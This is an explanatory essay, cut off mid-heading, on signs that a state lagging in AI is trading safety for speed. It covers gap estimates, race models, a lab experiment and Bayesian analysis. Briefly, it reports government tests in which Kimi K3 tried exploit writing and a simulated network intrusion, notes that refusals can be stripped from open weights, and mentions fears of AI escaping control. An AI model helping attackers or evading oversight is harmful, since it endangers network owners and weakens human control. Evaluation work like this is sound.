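# Observable signs that a state lagging in AI is trading safety for speed

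## What does it mean for a lagging AI state to trade safety for speed?

A state lags in artificial intelligence when its best AI systems are measurably behind those of the leading country. In 2026 the leader is the United States, and the main laggard is China. Companies build most of the systems in both countries, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in China. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, reason, produce software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities can help a criminal break into a computer network, and many researchers fear that later systems could help someone make weapons or could escape their operators' control. So developers test models before release and train them to refuse dangerous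 requests. That work takes time, staff and computing power, and a lagging country could save some of each by doing less of it.

Moving fast does not by itself show that a state has traded safety for speed. Ordinary competition also means moving fast for commercial or national advantage, and both leading and lagging developers do it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage as part of racing, whoever does it. Recklessness is narrower. It means knowingly accepting more danger than one's own earlier standard allowed, in order to catch up. A laboratory that has never checked its models for some danger may be careless, but it has not lowered its standard to gain speed.

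A company's decision to trade safety for speed counts as the state's only to the extent that the government ordered it, rewarded it or knowingly allowed it.

### How large the gap is

Analysts usually express the capability gap between leader and laggard as the number of months the laggard needs to match a given level of performance. For example, the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 on its release in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi was at least five months behind. The margin of error is wide. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4, which is below OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, to 159.3, which is level with the GPT-5.5 Pro that OpenAI released three days after Kimi.

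Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For the first months of 2026, Epoch gives an average of four months, but that figure compares open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download) with closed ones. Because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, it is a fair proxy for the national gap, though not a direct measure of it.

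Others say that there is hardly a gap left. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 AI Index, reported that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. In July the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put Chinese models "only months, not years" behind, according to Mint. Moonshot then released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI systems in a ranking of front-end coding and upset the American assumption of a lead of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

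Much of this disagreement comes from how the gap is measured. The Stanford chapter relies on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 points and Alibaba's 1,449. By the usual chess formula, voters would prefer the American model about 58% of the time. That sounds close, but voters' preferences are a weak guide to whether a model can finish a hard task, and the chapter warns that Arena standing may partly reflect adaptation to the site. Percentage gaps also mislead, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. On LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of only 3% in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year, but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

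Government testers, who keep some of their test questions private, find a wider gap. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own technical report was more favorable, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes. CAISI belongs to one of the two competitors, so its estimate calls for some caution, but Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has reached a roughly similar one. According to The Decoder, it puts the lag for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

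Estimates of the lag have recently grown again. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. After the American government tightened its rules on rented computing power, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the lag at as much as nine months. The best American model then scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of harder tests, and the best Chinese model scored 47. Most test results fit a lag of four to nine months at the end of 2026, though the gap appears to have closed in voters' preferences and on a few kinds of task.

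### From training run to release

In the main training run, the model learns to predict text over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The developer then tunes it on worked examples and tasks with checkable answers, and teaches it which requests to refuse. Next, staff and outside experts test the model's safety by looking for dangerous abilities, trying to talk it out of its refusals, and checking whether it pursues aims of its own. If they find problems, the developer should tune the model further, so testing has no fixed length.

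In China, a public service must then pass a security assessment, and its provider must file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that more than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025. A service built on an already filed model needs only a lighter local registration. By the middle of 2026, the United States had no binding federal requirement of this kind, though a presidential order in June had set up a voluntary 30-day cyber review. The last step is the launch, to a few customers or to everyone. The developer can run the model on its own servers or release it as a download, which can't be recalled.

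Each step offers ways to save time, and they differ a good deal in what they cost.

- In the main run, a developer can use better chips, or train on the answers of a stronger model (distillation). The first costs no safety at all. The second may pass on the stronger model's skills without its safeguards.
- In tuning, it can skimp on refusals and spend the effort on coding or mathematics.
- In testing, it can look for fewer dangers, stop at the first acceptable result, or test an unfinished version while tuning goes on. Testers who start early may lose nothing, unless the final version turns out to be more capable than the one they saw.
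- At the filing stage the saving is the government's to give, through a shorter review or an exemption.
- At launch, a developer can skip the limited trial, and with it the chance to catch a fault while the model is still under its control.

Safety testing costs little money compared with training. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put dangerous-capability tests at about $25 million, against $25–75 billion to train a coming flagship model. The estimate was then raised to 1% of training cost after people at AI laboratories said that complexity, personnel and delay would make up most of the burden. If that is about right, a lagging state that drops its tests gains weeks but saves little money.

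The end of the main training run has also become a poor point from which to measure the time to launch. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that tuning after the main run took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, with the main run's share falling from 67% to 7%. Developers therefore do far more work on capability between the main run and launch than they used to, so a long interval doesn't prove careful testing.

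### Three explanations for the same haste

If a laboratory in the lagging state launches a powerful model with weak safeguards, it may have been reckless, it may have been competing in the ordinary way, or it may have lacked the skill, staff or computing power to do better.

Kimi K3 is an example. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. On 23 July, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had asked the model to write working attacks on known software flaws and to break into a simulated corporate network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying either. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers switched off the safeguards of the closed American models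 to measure their full ability, so the results compare the models' skill at attack, not their safeguards. The testers did not say why Moonshot's safeguards were weak.

If Moonshot was reckless, its staff knew that the model would help an attacker and, to close the gap, released it under a looser standard than they had applied to earlier models or planned for this one. Internal test results would show this, as would a launch date moved up after a bad finding.

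On the competitive reading, Moonshot released the model when it was good enough to sell. Moonshot had little to gain from elaborate safeguards, because customers who defend networks want a model that does not refuse security work, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its refusals. An American firm that gave away a model of the same strength would face the same incentives. So if comparable open-weight releases from the United States have the same weakness, Kimi's weakness is not evidence about laggards in particular.

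A laboratory that lacked the people or chips for safety work would show the same signs as one that chose to skip it. DeepSeek had one-twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian, and Chinese researchers have less computing power to test ideas. In written testimony to a House of Representatives committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan blamed the shortage of computing power on American controls and limited capital: Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. These figures cover whole companies, not their safety teams, so they make a shortage of safety work plausible but don't prove it. A better test would be whether safeguards improve once a laboratory has more people and chips.

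The explanations can overlap, since a short-staffed company under commercial pressure may also be told to hurry, but they call for different responses. Threats and verification make sense against a government that knowingly accepts danger. Ordinary competition calls for rules that bind both sides. A laboratory that does not know how to test for cyber misuse would gain most from someone else's test suite.

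### The dispute over chip export controls

The difference matters in practice because the main American policy towards China's AI industry, export controls on advanced AI chips, works by widening the gap. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Under the new rule, summarised in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a Chinese-headquartered company with more than a set amount of computing power.

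One objection to measures that slow a lagging state is that they make it reckless. A government that believes advanced AI will decide the balance of power, and sees its rival trying to lock it out, has reason to hurry. Its laboratories have fewer chips, so assigning one to safety testing slows them more than it would slow an American company. Officials who want to go slowly lose the argument at home. The main premises come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who list slowing down competitors among a racing state's priorities and argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, which reduces safety.

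Astral Codex Ten rejects a related argument that making its own chips is perhaps China's fifth national priority, and that too large an American lead might panic Beijing into making it the first. It replies that China will pursue self-sufficiency in chips whatever Washington does, and that anyone who wants to keep the American lead small to avoid frightening China cannot also object that safety rules would shrink it.

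Graylin and Rosenwasser also oppose the controls, but for a different reason. They think the controls failed, since the gap narrowed over three years of restrictions while China built a cheaper and more independent industry. Their evidence also casts doubt on the charge of recklessness. They note that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chip after Washington allowed limited sales, although it was better than anything available domestically. A state that wanted the best possible models above all else would have taken the chips. But this episode concerns self-reliance, and a government willing to wait for domestic chips can still be careless about testing.

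Defenders of the controls start from the leader's position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Qian quotes, that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows, and so should keep that lead as large as possible for "breathing room". On this view, a six-month lead gives the leader up to six months for testing and repair. In support, Astral Codex Ten's writer calculates that if America has ten times China's computing power and safety rules add 1% or 2% to the cost of training, the rules would leave America with about 9.8 times, whereas large chip sales to China could cut the advantage to about twice. He took a tenfold advantage to be worth a lead of one to two years, which looks high compared with the four to nine months that testers measured in 2026.

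The controls may also make the laggard's own models less dangerous, whatever its intentions, because a weaker model does less harm if it is released with weak safeguards. Tests by UK AISI and CAISI give some idea of how much a lag can matter. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It never achieved the most serious kind of software break-in on 41 tasks, while those models did so on 20.

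Qian replies that when she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer beyond "more." If the leader never feels far enough ahead to use its lead for safety, the lead doesn't improve safety, and the laggard still faces whatever pressure the controls create.

Both sides could be partly right, because export controls could make each Chinese model weaker while also making each Chinese developer more tempted to skip a test. The net effect would then depend on how strongly a laggard's caution responds to the size of the gap, which theorists have tried to model and experimenters have tried to measure. Controls also make it harder for outsiders to judge a developer's caution from its release schedule. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has pushed back its releases because it cannot get enough advanced chips, and a delay of that kind is not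 evidence of caution.

### Five proposed signs

Nobody outside can observe a government's willingness to accept danger, so analysts have to work from indicators, things they can observe that may be evidence of the hidden choice. A sign is useful to the extent that it turns up more often under recklessness than under ordinary competition. Five are worth examining in turn:

- Faster releases: the time between a developer's major models, or between the end of training and launch, gets shorter.
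- Looser filing rules: the government asks for less, or reviews it more quickly, before a service may open to the public.
- Less testing before release: developers run or publish fewer checks for dangerous abilities, misuse and loss of control.
- Government orders to accelerate: leaders set targets and deadlines, as in China's "AI Plus" plan, which according to Mint calls for new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% penetration by 2027.
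- Espionage: the state or its companies take models, methods or chips that they cannot obtain openly, whether by theft, large-scale distillation or smuggling.

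## What do theory and experiments predict that a laggard will do?

In most mathematical models of technology races, a laggard cuts corners to catch up only under certain conditions. A laggard that is far behind has little reason to cut corners, because that still wouldn't let it win. In some models the greater danger comes from the leader, which drops its own precautions when a rival gets close.

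All of these models look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing its own choice alone.

### The basic race model

The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A weaker team can therefore overtake a stronger one by dropping precautions.

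Only the winning team builds the AI. The team succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 runs a 20% risk of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with an enmity of 1 values it no more than a disaster.

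Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are. Call the leader's safety level s, its lead over the runner-up Δ, and the enmity e. To win, the runner-up must set its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). It will stay out of the fight as long as the first amount is no larger than the second, which works out as s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as careful as it can be without losing, so it chooses:

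safety of the leader = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.05, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90%. The runner-up could win only by cutting its safety to just under 0.05. It gains nothing by doing so, because it expects the same payoff of 0.05 from letting the leader win (0.1 × 0.5). With a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. Once the lead reaches 0.5, the leader takes every precaution. If enmity rises to 1, leads of 0.05 and 0.4 leave risks of 95% and 60%.

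A lead of 1 here equals the time a runner-up could gain by going from every precaution to none. If full precautions would take a year, a six-month lead counts as 0.5, but if they would take two months, it counts as 3 and the leader can take every precaution at any level of enmity. So the four to nine months by which Chinese models trail could be a large lead or a small one. Astral Codex Ten's estimate that safety tests add about 1% to the cost of training would make it a large one, since skipping the tests would save little time. Holding back a finished model for half a year would cause a much longer delay, and would make the same lead look small.

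In this version of the model the leader always wins, so the runner-up's own carelessness never causes the disaster. The runner-up adds to the risk only by being close behind, which pushes the leader to be less careful. A wider gap therefore lowers the risk, and adding teams raises it because the top two are then likely to be closer together. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 67% risk of disaster for two teams and 83% for five.

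If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams do take more risk, which is the closest the model comes to the popular picture of a reckless laggard. With two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by (1 + enmity), up to 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while a team with 1.2 chooses 0.8. But the stronger team still wins, so a disaster is likely only if every team is weak. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

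The version with known capabilities probably fits the United States and China better, since anyone can test a released model. It fits less well for unreleased models.

### When a laggard gambles and when it waits

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models two states that repeatedly choose whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows or a weaker, safer one. The more powerful version makes the state more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

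A laggard's behavior depends on enmity and on how effective its less advanced technology is. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even with its best version, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If enmity is high and its technology is fairly effective, it gambles by deploying early. In that case, catching up reduces the shared danger because the laggard has less need to gamble. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a race, where the runner most tempted to take a short cut is a little way behind. Runners who are neck and neck have a good chance of winning honestly, and those far behind give up.

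In one worked example, where one state is a level ahead and enmity is low (0.3), behaviour changes sharply with the risk of disaster from each use of the most powerful version. Below about 17%, both states use it. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can wait, and above 20% the leader can wait too. These thresholds are for the least dangerous equilibrium, so real states could behave more dangerously.

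In the example, if safety researchers cut the risk of each use from 18% to 16%, the laggard stops waiting and the total danger goes up. So an outsider who sees only that a laggard deployed sooner can't tell whether it has become reckless or its technology has become safer.

A laggard that expects to lose might also bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. A state that seeks such a deal is probably not being reckless.

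### Adding luck and secrecy

In the basic model, the state with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. Two states still trade safety for performance, but better performance only improves a state's odds, by an amount that depends on what they call decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 1, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning, and at 10 it gives 88%. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety barely improves a state's odds, so both states are careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager expect this to be normal early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which line of research will work.

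When decisiveness is very high and capabilities are known, the leader's safety level in the model is again lead divided by enmity, and the laggard's is (1 − enmity) times the leader's. With an enmity of 0.5, widening the lead from 0.05 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level from 0.1 to 0.8 and the laggard's from 0.05 to 0.4. Both become more careful as the gap widens, but at any given gap the laggard is less careful than the leader, and the difference is large when enmity is high. At an enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's level is 0.44 and the laggard's is 0.04.

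If a Chinese laboratory tests less than an American one at a single moment, that fits the model whatever the size of the gap between them. A change over time would be more informative. If the gap widened and the laggard then tested less, that would contradict the model's prediction.

Secrecy can reverse the effect of the capability gap. When states know their own capability but not their rivals', weaker states choose lower safety levels, as in the basic model. Whether secrecy is more dangerous than openness depends on decisiveness. Openness can reveal a wide gap, which calms the race, or a narrow one, which makes it worse. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once decisiveness passes 6.

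Two historical cases illustrate the model. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but knew that they were far behind and did not race. Both cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, not as tests. In the missile case, the United States hurried because it thought it was behind, which is not quite the same as lowering its safety standards.

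Emery-Xu and colleagues then drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's technology can cause one too, the race becomes more dangerous, because a cautious state slows only itself but shares the added safety with its rivals. This version of the model fits AI better. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was not the world's best model when it came out, but it could still break into a simulated corporate network. In the basic model, a wide gap makes the laggard's carelessness harmless, but a laggard that releases its models to the public can do harm however far behind it is.

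### A follower that races without adding to the danger

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. The firms choose only how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed pace that neither controls. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

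Only the more capable firm's position affects the current level of danger, so the follower can develop at full speed without adding to the danger at that moment. In the two equilibria that the paper concentrates on, the follower does so however large or small the gap is. In the racing equilibrium, neither firm ever slows down. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader may slow down or pause until the follower catches up. If safety research is not too far behind, both firms then advance no faster than safety research does.

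Whether racing, pacing or both can occur depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example, safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development, and a firm gains twice as much from its own progress as it loses from its rival's. If the danger of racing is below 0.5, firms that start level can't sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or pace, and above 1 racing is no longer an equilibrium.

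At a danger of 0.9, a leader with a small head start chooses its speed based on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races too, because racing earns it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit and slowing down earns 0.3396. It slows down only if it expects the rival to do the same. A laggard's expected behaviour after catching up therefore matters more than its speed while it is behind.

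Fudenberg and Koh have no general result on whether a wider gap raises the total danger. The firms in their model don't choose how much safety work to do, so the model can't represent a laggard that skips tests.

Their last result concerns hidden models. It assumes that the firms start with equal capability and that each sees its rival's capability only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement can build a lead before the other can react. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the delay is six months, that lead is worth three months of full-speed development. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough. A long wait between training and launch can therefore make a race more likely, because rivals learn later what the developer has built.

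Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though they wrote the model for firms that care only about profit.

### The 2026 laboratory experiment

The models assume that players work out their best choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports what people did in such a race. The experiment paired volunteers recruited online and told each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

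In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe simultaneously and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From round five on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race would last nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

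Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of their moves that were Unsafe. If every move was Unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

These rules reward players for choosing Unsafe occasionally but punish them for choosing it too often. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win outright with 110.4 points and, even in the 90% group, have only a 10% chance of losing them. If both players in that group always chose Unsafe, they would keep an average of 6.8 points each.

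Before collecting data, the experimenters registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group, and a player's choice of gamble did not significantly predict Unsafe moves.

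The experimenters added the 10% group later, after the first players did not behave as their original model predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in the regressions described below. The groups also differed in nationality, since South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

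### Does falling behind drive unsafe choices?

The claim in the paper's title is based on analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. Their regressions on 2,888 decisions estimate how a player's position, the opponent's last move and other factors changed the odds of an Unsafe choice. In the most detailed regression, the coefficient for race position is −0.296 (p = 0.048), so each step of lead cuts the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, and each step behind raises them by about 34%.

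But that number applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. It also depends on including the player's first move of the game as a factor. Without that factor, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the regression adds 0.466 to the coefficient on position, which makes it positive, at about +0.17 if the opponent had played Safe. In that situation, players who were behind were less likely than players who were ahead to choose Unsafe again. A simpler regression, which gives position a single effect across all situations, has a coefficient of +0.106. The sign is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests, though the estimate is not significant at the usual 5% level.

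Even the supportive figure doesn't show that falling behind caused anything, because the experimenters never gave one player a handicap. Players fell behind because of their own and their opponents' earlier choices, usually by playing Safe more often. An experiment that started randomly chosen players two steps behind would test the claim much better.

The opponent's last move is a better predictor of Unsafe play. In the most detailed regression, its coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), so for a player who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 84% higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The opponent's last move was significant in all four regressions that included it. In the preregistered analysis, however, which allows each pair of players its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient drops to 0.282 (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may reflect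 differences between pairs. Race position also just misses significance in that analysis (p = 0.064).

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who switch to strategies that earn more. When the maximum risk was 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At higher risks, the best strategy was to copy the opponent after a first move of Unsafe (at 60%) or Safe (at 90%). The simulation matched the experiment best when the simulated players behaved quite randomly, so it gives only modest support to the idea that people copy their rivals.

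The participants were playing for a few pounds, and their setbacks harmed nobody else. A government faces a danger that other countries share, and it answers to advisers, voters or a party. So the experiment can't show how China would behave. It does suggest that people may drop precautions because a rival did, which is its most useful result for observers and would apply to leaders as well as laggards. If American and Chinese developers both loosen their testing within a few months of each other, copying would explain it at least as well as a laggard's desperation.

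### What an outsider should see

The models make different predictions about the effect of widening the gap, which is one reason theory alone cannot settle the dispute over chip export controls. The predictions below assume that each side knows roughly how capable the other is, unless the table mentions secrecy.

| Source | Laggard's risk-taking as the gap widens | Total danger as the gap widens | Behaviour to look for |
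|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The runner-up has less reason to challenge | Falls | The leader cuts precautions when a rival gets close and restores them when it pulls ahead |
| Stafford and colleagues | Rises if enmity is high and the laggard can still win, then falls once it can't | Rises, then falls | A hostile laggard launches early from just behind and becomes more careful after catching up |
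| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Falls | Falls | Both sides cut precautions when they learn that they are close; under secrecy, a state that thinks it is weak cuts more |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Not modelled; the follower develops at full speed at any gap | No general rule | The laggard hurries whatever its attitude to risk, and the leader slows only if it expects the laggard to slow after catching up |
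| Fernández Domingos and Han | Mixed evidence | Not measured | Each side drops precautions soon after the other does |

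## How can a sign of recklessness be told from a sign of competition?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower develops at full speed however far behind it is, so an observer can't infer its attitude to danger from its speed. Intelligence analysts, who often face this problem, call evidence diagnostic if it makes one explanation more likely relative to the others.

A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause fever (Heuer, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 1999). Similarly, a shorter gap between two model releases shows that a developer is in a hurry, but not why.

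Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes a method that starts with a list of every reasonable explanation. The analyst draws a grid with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, judging how well that item fits each explanation. The analyst removes evidence that fits them all equally well, then works down the columns and tries to rule explanations out, because it is easy to compile a long list of evidence for almost any reasonable idea. The explanation with the least evidence against it is probably the best one.

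The chapter illustrates this with an invented grid on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation has no diagnostic value, since he might say one thing and do another. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are somewhat diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning an attack. A lagging government's promise to put safety first is like Saddam's statement, because careful and reckless governments would both make it. Kimi K3's weak safeguards also fit all three explanations for haste. A launch date brought forward after a bad test result would point much more to recklessness.

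More evidence doesn't help if all of it fits every explanation. *GroundWork* (2026), which presents a software tool for this kind of analysis, gives the example of an analyst comparing two opposed five-year forecasts about a gap in magnet supply. The tool found plenty of relevant evidence, but most of it described problems that both forecasts assumed.

Missing evidence should be judged the same way. In 1998 American intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer advises anyone about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether evidence would be visible if the suspicion were true. If a laboratory hides a bad test result, outsiders may see no sign of it.

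### Does the method work?

American law has required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind since 2004, but RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that the agencies had made little effort to check whether the techniques worked.

*Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested Heuer's method on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just been trained in the method and had to use it, while the rest worked as they liked. All read about a detainee from an invented region with four tribes. They learned what share of the population each tribe made up and how common 12 traits were in each, then estimated the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe.

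The trained analysts were much better at judging which traits were informative. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the traits' real usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group. But their answers were no better. Their probabilities were off by 0.26 on average and the untrained group's by 0.21, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The trained analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100% but totaled 177% on average, compared with 154% in the untrained group.

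Mandel and colleagues blame the way the method combines evidence. It counts only the evidence against each explanation, so an explanation with four strongly supporting items and one strongly contrary item ranks below one with almost no support and a single mildly contrary item. It also has no step for base rates, meaning how common each possibility is before any evidence comes in. Dhami et al. (2019) examined how the same analysts had used their information and found that those using the method were less likely to take the tribes' population shares into account.

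The method did no better with vaguer evidence. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) asked 227 Canadian graduates whether graffiti was the work of gang members or street artists, using reports from informants of varying reliability. Those who used the method were no more consistent than those who didn't, and they gave weight to evidence that supported both answers equally.

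These were short, artificial puzzles, so they are weak evidence about a team that studies a foreign AI programme for years. Still, they suggest keeping Heuer's question about how well each sign fits each explanation and dropping his way of adding up the answers. Heuer also mentions a more exact version of the question, which is how probable the evidence would be if a given explanation were true. An analyst who has answered that for each explanation can use probability theory to combine the answers.

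### Putting numbers on a sign

The likelihood ratio of a sign is its probability if the state is reckless, divided by its probability if the state is merely competing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, takes a simple form if the belief is written as odds:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 20% chance that a lagging state is reckless and an 80% chance that it is merely competing, a category that here includes states without the capacity for safety work. The odds of recklessness are then 1 to 4, or 0.25.

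Suppose that a sign such as faster releases appears in 90% of reckless states and 75% of merely competing ones. Its likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 75, or 1.2. Seeing it raises the odds that a state is reckless from 0.25 to 0.3, or from a probability of 20% to about 23%. So the analyst has learned very little, although nearly every reckless state shows the sign.

A rarer sign appears in 30% of reckless states and 3% of competing ones, so its likelihood ratio is 10. If 200 of 1,000 states are reckless and 800 are competing, the sign appears in 60 of the reckless states and 24 of the competing ones. Seeing the sign therefore raises the odds that a state is reckless from 0.25 to 2.5, which is a probability of about 71%.

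The absence of a sign is also evidence. The rare sign is missing in 70% of reckless states and 97% of competing ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.72, so not seeing it lowers the probability of recklessness from 20% to about 15%. The drop is small because most reckless states don't show the sign either.

| Invented sign | Appears if reckless | Appears if merely competing | Probability of recklessness if seen | Probability if not seen |
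|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 75% | 23% | 9% |
| Rare | 30% | 3% | 71% | 15% |

The common sign is more useful when it is missing. Not speeding up at all would be unusual for any competitor and more unusual for a reckless one, so the probability of recklessness would fall to 9%. This assumes outsiders would notice the sign if it were there. If reckless states hid the rare sign so well that observers saw it in only 6% of them, failing to see it would leave the probability at about 19%.

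The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. The same rare sign would move an analyst who began at 5% to about 34%, and one who began at 50% to 91%. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) gives the example of a medical test that detects 99% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. A positive test multiplies the odds of having the disease by about 50. But if only 0.5% of people have it, someone who tests positive has only about a one in five chance of being ill.

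### When two signs count as one

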